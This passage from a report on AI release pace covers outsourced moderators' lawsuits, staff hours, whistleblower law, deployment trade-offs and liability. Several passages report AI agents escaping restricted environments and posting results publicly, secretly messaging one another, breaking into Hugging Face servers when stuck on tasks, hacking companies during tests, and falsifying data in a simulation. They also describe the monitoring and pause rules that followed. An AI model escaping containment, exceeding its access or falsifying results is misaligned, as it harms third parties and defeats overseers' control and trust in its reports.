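Kenyan workers have made more progress in court. More than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed a union in May 2023, according to BHRRC's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Moderators also sued Meta over mass dismissals. Meta argued that it hadn't employed them and that a Kenyan court had no authority over a foreign company. Meta lost its appeal in September 2024, according to Musambi's (2024) *Appellate court rules that Meta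 can be sued in Kenya*. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether Meta did anything wrong.

In a separate suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million (more than $900,000) each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026, a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). These cases are about social media, but a ruling that the client shares responsibility could also affect companies that outsource AI training.

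Another Kenyan ruling could matter just as much. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gives outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from a workplace's collective agreements. A company saves less by outsourcing if the contractor's staff can claim the same terms as its own employees.

### Long weeks at the developers

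The evidence about engineers' hours is mostly anecdotal. In February 2025, The New York Times reported on a memo in which Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity and warned that working longer could cause burnout. That October, The Wall Street Journal described researchers and executives at leading developers who worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that his team had built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks, often working until 11 or midnight, though his account of the company was mostly positive.

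Reporters look for striking cases, and frontier developers don't publish surveys of their staff's hours. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an 80-hour week is normal or something a few people do before a launch.

Research on other workers gives reason for concern. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work at least 55 hours a week have about a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40. The extra hours may also achieve little. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel found from records of British munitions workers in the First World War that they produced hardly more in 70 hours than in 56. Testing models is very different from factory work, but a tired tester could easily miss a strange line in a transcript.

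Staff turnover is easier to measure than burnout. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's new staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Both companies were racing, so the race alone can't explain the difference. Many people leave for a better offer. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that several key employees of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, returned to OpenAI within a week in January 2026. Others leave because they disagree with their employer. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026) reports that senior researchers left as OpenAI moved computing power and staff from long-term research to improving ChatGPT faster. These departures were an effect of the pace, though a different one from exhaustion.

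Engineers also have much better choices than data workers. Developers pay some researchers millions of dollars a year, and researchers who tire of one company can often move to another. A quarter of the surveyed American data workers relied on public assistance. Someone who accepts an 80-hour week for very high pay and interesting work has less to complain about, though it's harder to refuse when the whole team works those hours. If tired staff miss a dangerous fault, it can also harm users, who had no say in the hours.

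### The strain of testing and objecting

Unlike content moderators, red-teamers have to write as an abuser would to find out whether a model will help one, and a successful attack produces the material they hoped not to see. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that this role-playing creates mental health needs of its own. They compare red-teamers with actors, therapists and war photographers, who have ways of separating themselves from their work. The paper makes a case for support but doesn't measure how many red-teamers suffer.

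Automated attacks can spare people some of this work, though someone still has to read a sample of the results. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at a Google contractor, suggested in the union's survey that nobody should work with sensitive content for more than six months to a year. Workers could then move to other tasks at the same pay. Developers would lose some experienced testers to rotation, but they also lose testers when people can't bear the work any longer.

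Safety staff who object to a release face a different strain, because they may feel responsible for what the model does but most can only advise. The sociologist Robert Karasek (1979) found in Swedish and American surveys that mental strain was greatest in jobs with high demands and little control over the work. A safety tester with three days to examine a model and no power to delay its release has that kind of job, as does a rater with five minutes per task. No published study measures how common such strain is among developers' safety staff.

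### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI staff also risked a great deal of money by speaking out after they left. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. When some asked for more time to get legal advice, OpenAI insisted that they sign within seven days.

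Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later described Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about the clause. OpenAI soon dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

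OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it could still keep people quiet. People who had watched OpenAI test its models from the inside couldn't safely describe what they had seen, and outsiders couldn't tell whether their silence meant they were satisfied.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had also fired safety staff before. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers, one of whom worked on safety, for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Later, it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

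The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni are the most relevant to outside testing. By 2 October 2026, news reports said that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later, the Associated Press published both sides' accounts in a story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

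OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

The fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him because of the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

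Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that has just suffered a serious security incident has good reason to control the details, and someone with good motives can still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI hasn't explained which rule they broke or how. The three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if OpenAI was right. Employees now know they could lose their jobs over how they work with METR, but haven't been told what to avoid.

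### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report dangers from frontier models. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
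| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company with authority to act |

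SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop protected employees from making such reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one couldn't lawfully block them from reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 leaves large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an employee who thinks a chatbot is unsafe for a suicidal teenager would usually have to rely on other laws. Concerns about hurried testing are also hard to raise under it. Skipping a test that a company's published framework promises could be a breach, but giving testers three days instead of 20 breaks no rule if the framework doesn't set a minimum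 testing time.

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators either, so it probably doesn't cover Korbak's communications with METR, whatever they contained. Legislators could extend the law to cover disclosures to approved evaluators, with rules for protecting security details.

Contractors are the largest group left out of whistleblower protections. An early version of SB 53 would have covered some contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law covers only employees. The federal bill would protect independent contractors, though American law may not help workers at an outsourcing company in Nairobi. Tighanimine and colleagues found that Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted five years after a worker left, and allowed Sama to seek a court order against anyone who broke them.

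## When does waiting do more harm than releasing?

Testing protects people from a model's faults but delays its benefits. If a new model would help researchers find a treatment, some patients may die while the developer finishes its tests. Amodei, who now wants the industry to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of early release also argue that it makes AI safer, because developers learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory.

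### Learning from real use

OpenAI calls this second argument iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

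OpenAI now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems. If each is only a little more capable than the last, a mistake with one does limited damage, and developers can learn from it before the next system arrives. Society also gets time to adapt. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the history. He says OpenAI also released GPT-2 in steps, shared what it learned at each stage, and was appropriately cautious. If he is right, iterative deployment can be slow and doesn't justify rushing a release.

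There is good evidence that real use reveals things that tests miss. In 2022, after two years of giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and later models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. For example, it had worried about disinformation but also found people promoting dubious medical products.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example. A few staff had been using a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and it got around restrictions in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only in OpenAI's internal chat system. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added software that monitors a whole task instead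 of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor.

Scale explains part of this advantage. Suppose a fault turns up once in a million conversations. Testers would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases on the first day. If the company took a month to notice and fix the fault, about 300 cases would occur. If it first released the model to only 1% of its users, it could expect about three cases in a month and would still have a 95% chance of at least one. A limited release can therefore reveal the fault while causing a hundredth of the harm, provided someone recognises it.

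### When a mistake can't be undone

OpenAI's July post says that testing must be combined with limited access, close monitoring, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier one. Any harm done before a pause or rollback also has to be small or reversible. OpenAI quickly took down the results its model had posted, but other people had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. The method was a harmless way to train small models in fewer steps. If the model had posted instructions for a weapon, taking them down would have achieved very little.

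Withdrawal can also be slow even when it is possible. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering within days, but withdrawals have been slower in medicine. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examines medicines that companies or regulators withdrew after linking them to deaths. Deaths were reported sooner for more recent drugs, but the time from those reports to withdrawal did not consistently shorten, so better monitoring did not lead to faster action by itself. According to the study, a drug's profitability may also influence how its maker responds, and the same could be true of a popular chatbot.

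Open-weight releases fail these conditions most clearly, because the developer can't monitor, repair or recall the copies that other people run. A developer could offer the model as an online service first and publish the weights after some months of use. That would reveal many ordinary faults, but it wouldn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards.

Withholding open models can also harm defenders. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the 2026 break-in, according to OpenAI (2026). A rule withholding such models to keep attackers from using them would also have denied them to Hugging Face.

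Learning from mistakes is also a bad way to deal with rare disasters, because the first mistake may be unacceptable and a good record is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company thinks a model's yearly risk of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. After a year without a disaster, the probability that the risk is 1 in 50 falls only from 50% to 49.5%.

The argument for small steps also depends on how fast AI improves. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor in one outside company's hacking tests. Amodei argues that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026 because AI is helping build its successors. Developers can keep the steps small by releasing more often, but then they have less time to learn from each release. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

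### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at RAND, made the best-known attempt to count what delay costs. They modelled the introduction of driverless cars in the United States, where more than 37,000 people died on the roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
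|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | From the start |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing the cars early instead of 20 years later saves 520,000 more lives, because people start switching to safer cars sooner and the cars improve faster the more they are driven. That averages about 500 additional deaths for each week of delay. Most of those deaths would come much later, because a delay now postpones the years when safe cars would be common. This is the strongest case for speed, since even a short delay could lead to many deaths if it pushed back a whole technology.

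Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios. The model assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day and then keep improving, which makes this result less surprising. Nobody had an accepted way to check whether a particular car was safer than a human driver. Proving it on public roads before release could take decades, because fatal crashes are rare per mile. Kalra's husband had co-founded a robotics company and worked on Google's driverless cars, although RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

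Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". John Thornhill makes a similar argument about AI in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), warning that a disaster could lead to public fury and excessive regulation. Something like this happened to Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of misrepresenting its cars' safety, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. But the backlash mostly hurt one company, and its rival Waymo kept growing.

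#### Waymo in 2026

Waymo has since produced much better evidence about safety than RAND had in 2017. The company's own analyses show that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They provide less evidence about deaths, which are much rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

These results support putting very safe cars on the road. Waymo tested for years with safety drivers behind the wheel and expanded from one city to the next, so the results don't show that it should have launched when its cars were only 10% better than human drivers.

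On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem returned despite the company's corrective steps. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

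The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to people repairing a road, who never agreed to share it with driverless cars. However, iterative deployment is supposed to work this way. The regulator could see the fault, and Waymo could take every car off the freeways while keeping the service that worked. It is less encouraging that the problem returned after May, which shows that a company can withdraw its cars quickly and still take longer to fix them.

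The comparison with AI models is loose. A driverless car replaces a known danger, so researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Most uses of a chatbot have no such baseline, and a frontier model could do much more harm than a car crash. RAND's late scenario postponed a technology for 20 years, while a few more weeks of testing usually postpone one version of a product that people already have. Those users go without the new model's improvements for that time, which may matter a lot to a security team and very little to someone drafting an email.

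### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approvals provide a more direct test of whether hurried decisions are worse. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for urgently needed drugs and 12 months for ordinary ones, shortened to ten after 1997.

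*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the original results, 14% of the deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Daniel Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 deadline drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but with so few cases, a handful of errors can noticeably change the result.

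The FDA may approve simple drugs early and still be reviewing difficult ones as the deadline approaches. If so, the drugs themselves could also explain the later problems.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues addressed some of these doubts with a larger set of drugs. After adjusting for the disease treated, how new the treatment was, and the company's experience, they found that deadline drugs had nearly seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal and more than three times the odds of a new black-box warning. Before the law existed, approvals had not bunched up at those points in the review. When Congress shortened the limit from 12 months to ten, the bunching moved to the tenth month. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the last stages of a review, when officials discuss remaining doubts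 and decide how to warn doctors and patients.

Approvals rushed to meet calendar deadlines are better evidence that haste itself is harmful, because the deadlines have nothing to do with the drugs. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge at the ends of months and before holidays. December alone had about 20% of approvals, compared with about 8% if they were evenly spread. Drugs approved in these surges were linked to more adverse effects, and hurried review is a likely explanation.

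Even so, faster approval may have been worth it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm was much lower, at about 56,000 years, though it counts only harm from drugs that were later withdrawn.

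The law also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 staff in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, so some of the time saved came from having more people. The benefits of faster approval therefore aren't evidence for doing less checking.

The FDA reviews evidence from years of clinical trials and doesn't earn money when a drug sells, while an AI developer runs many of the tests itself and gains from the release. A patient with a fatal illness may also have no alternative to a new drug, while most people waiting for a new model have an older one. The drug studies are decent evidence that people make worse decisions when they rush to meet a fixed date. But they don't show how many days of testing a model needs, and they suggest that a longer testing period could still end in a rush.

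### What delay leaves unchanged inside the company

Delaying a release protects people only from what the public might do with a model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was a research system that OpenAI never planned to release.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, although many were supposed to work alone and offline. An OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, on-call staff followed a security alert to the agents' messages and decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI tightened its security in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage. The staff leading that response didn't understand why the messages mattered, and the hacking tests resumed.

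OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, running their own code on 41 of its servers and copying private data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

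The model was probably more dangerous in this test than it would have been as a public product. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked computer systems during the same hacking tasks, and found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. It found that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

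Testers have to turn off a model's refusals to measure its full ability, but they can still monitor the model without lowering its score. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It expects staff to pause the work after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Extra time with outside testers carries some of the same risk. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during hacking tests run by other organisations. UK AISI, one of those organisations, had allowed internet access to make its test realistic.

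At a briefing on 29 September, Alan Chan of GovAI warned that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2 October 2026). He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name one. He also said that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model. Anthropic's account supports part of his warning. The company said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring and filters used on public versions.

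If staff keep using a dangerous model freely while its release is on hold, the public gets none of the benefits but still bears some of the risk. OpenAI avoided part of this problem with Astra by restricting in-house work as well as delaying the release.

### Which faults are worth waiting for

An extra week of testing is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay causes. The testing-time formula given earlier treated the possible harm as fixed, but that harm also depends on how quickly the developer could notice and repair a fault after release.

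The most common faults aren't necessarily the ones that justify delaying a release. As an invented example, suppose a week's delay costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of revealing a fault in the model's arithmetic. If the developer would otherwise fix that fault a few days after release, when it had cost users $1 million, the delay prevents an average of $500,000 in losses and isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the week has only a 1% chance of revealing a jailbreak, but the jailbreak would have a 10% chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster. The delay then prevents an average of $10 million in losses, and the developer should wait.

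Extra time achieves little if nobody knows what to do with it. Amodei thinks a general slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the kinds of deception or attack researchers wanted to study. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. A few more weeks of laboratory testing also won't reveal harms that take months of use to develop.

Extra testing time matters most for dangers that nobody can reverse, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Once a person has learned how to make one, withdrawing the model doesn't help. The same is true of any serious weakness in an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix every copy after release.

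Faults that users won't notice also deserve extra testing time. If a chatbot is rude, thousands of people will complain on the first day. But if an agent occasionally falsifies data, as Astra did in one of Apollo's simulations, its users may rely on the results for months. Testers who know the right answers have a much better chance of catching the false data.

When a model is good at hacking, a limited release can be better than either waiting or releasing to everyone. Defenders can use the model to repair their software before most attackers get it. This helps only if defenders make the repairs, so a developer should check their progress before choosing a date for the public release.

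A developer should nearly always test its fix for a serious fault before releasing it. By then it knows the danger is real and knows what to test, and repeating an attack that took six hours to find shouldn't take weeks.

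## Can liability, insurance or taxes make developers bear the cost?

In the earlier invented example, a developer that bore only a tenth of the harm stopped testing after 2.8 weeks, although 12 weeks would have been best for everyone. Courts and governments can raise that share. Liability makes a developer pay the people it has harmed. Insurance turns that uncertain payment into a regular premium, and a tax or deposit makes the developer pay before anyone gets hurt.

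### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused their injury. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

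In the invented example, the remaining expected harm after 2.8 weeks of testing is about $200 million. Another week would reduce it by $44 million and cost $5 million, so releasing the model at 2.8 weeks would be negligent. After 12 weeks, another week would reduce expected harm by only $4.4 million, less than the week would cost, so the developer could release the model without being negligent. A court that applied the formula perfectly would therefore give developers a reason to test for 12 weeks.

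A race makes this harder. If a rival's approaching release raises the cost of a week's delay to $50 million, the developer can argue that a week of testing worth $44 million was too expensive. The court should ignore any part of the $50 million that would go to the rival, but a jury may struggle to separate it from the real cost of delay.

A product liability claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. The claimant must show that the product had a dangerous defect, for example in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. Many American states expect the claimant to describe a reasonable, safer design. In California, a claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

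American courts go further for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, where the claimant doesn't need to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer under this kind of strict liability would pay for accidents even after 12 weeks of testing. It would still stop testing at 12 weeks, because a thirteenth week would cost more than it saved. But it would have a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, and to shelve a model whose remaining risk was greater than its benefits.

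| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How short testing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation, harm | Evidence of a lack of care |
| Product defect | A dangerous defect, causation, harm | Can help to show that a safer design was possible |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm | Irrelevant to whether the developer pays, though it may increase punitive damages |

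### When hurried testing becomes evidence

The classic example of a judgment that mentions a company's haste is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), in which a California appeal court upheld an award to a boy who was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision. The court described the car as a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weak fuel tank, and fixing it would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Haste was only part of the case, though, because Ford had done the tests and sold the car anyway.

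Someone suing an AI developer would look for similar documents, such as a plan for six weeks of tests and a log that covers only two, or a tester's request for more time. A jury can treat a company's safety framework as evidence of what the company thought reasonable, though breaking the framework doesn't automatically make the company negligent. Showing that its rivals test just as little may not help the company. In the *T. J. Hooper* case (1932), Judge Hand found tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. Lawyers could use the EU code's figure of 20 business days as a benchmark.

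Connecting the missing test to the injury is harder. The Raines face this problem with OpenAI's hurried week of tests before GPT-4o's release, because those tests looked for catastrophic dangers. A claim that OpenAI did not test long conversations fits the harm much better.

Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so a developer can avoid paying for harm that is spread across many people. Suppose a chatbot raised the number of suicides among its users from 1,400 a week to 1,414. The chance that it had caused any particular death would be about 1%, so statistics alone would not win any case, and the developer would pay for none of the 14 additional deaths. Chat logs can make some individual cases much stronger, but similar evidence may not exist when a product makes many people slightly worse off.

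American courts also generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. California allows such evidence in strict product liability cases, so if a developer added a missing test after an accident, a claimant there could use the change as evidence against the developer. Leaving the fault in place would still be far riskier.

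### How courts have treated chatbots

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI proceed. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after using the company's chatbots. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

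An age check that doesn't work is clearly a defect in the app. It is less clear whether a sentence that encourages someone to die is also a defect, because the company designed the system that produced it but nobody at the company wrote it. Conway's ruling left this open to argument, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling because the parties settled.

Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google, a co-defendant that had close ties to the company, joined the settlement. Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that the amount is secret. The payment still costs the company that makes it, but other developers can't learn from it what a similar failure would cost them. The public figures are for other kinds of claim, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic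 agreed in 2025 to pay authors over its use of pirated books.

The cases against OpenAI are less advanced. California's courts have combined a dozen of the families' suits, and KQED reported in late 2026 that it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits in October, including the one over Mathias Habib's death.

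In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, people injured by someone else's use of a model will find negligence very hard to prove. Since January 2026, California has barred a different defence, so developers sued there cannot escape liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

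#### The states and the $17 billion settlement

In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 47 states that Facebook and Instagram features had addicted children, for $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Because the settlement concerned social media, it doesn't establish what developers would have to pay for unsafe AI. But it is relevant to the states' suits against OpenAI, since Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the claims in those suits resemble the ones against Meta.

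States can often avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, proving that a company caused a particular child's illness, by arguing instead that it deceived the public. Meta's payment was about 8% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta also agreed to limit how long children could use its apps each day, and such a limit may protect them more than the money does.

Another new case seeks a change in conduct rather than compensation. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The complaint cites the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents in which agents acted without human direction. A court order could stop a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone else, but California law requires private claimants like the nonprofits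 to show first that they lost money or property because of the practices.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive makes clear that software, including AI systems and programs people use over the internet, is a product. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the older rules would normally apply to it unless OpenAI later changes it substantially.

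A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of personal property or data. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

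The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect a model. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer can rebut these presumptions, so good test records can help its defence.

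A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have found, so a company can't use it if a known test would have revealed the defect, even if the company had only three days for testing.

But the directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind the break-in. An earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including some that companies might bring, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after agents caused incidents during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist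 allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing them back. One Green member in favour argued that we don't excuse other products that cause harm, such as a phone charger that explodes, by calling them innovative.

### Disasters too large to pay for

No company can pay more than it has. If an accident cost $10 trillion and Anthropic could hand over its entire $1.5 trillion valuation, 85% of the harm would still fall on others. With the same expected harm as before, $400 million, a developer that paid only the other 15% would test for 4.4 weeks instead of 12. In reality, its shares would collapse after such a disaster, leaving it much less to hand over, and many of the people with a claim might be dead.

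Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggests a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he wants courts to award punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen, even if nobody was malicious or reckless. He would also apply strict liability to advanced AI development because it is unusually dangerous, and require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities.

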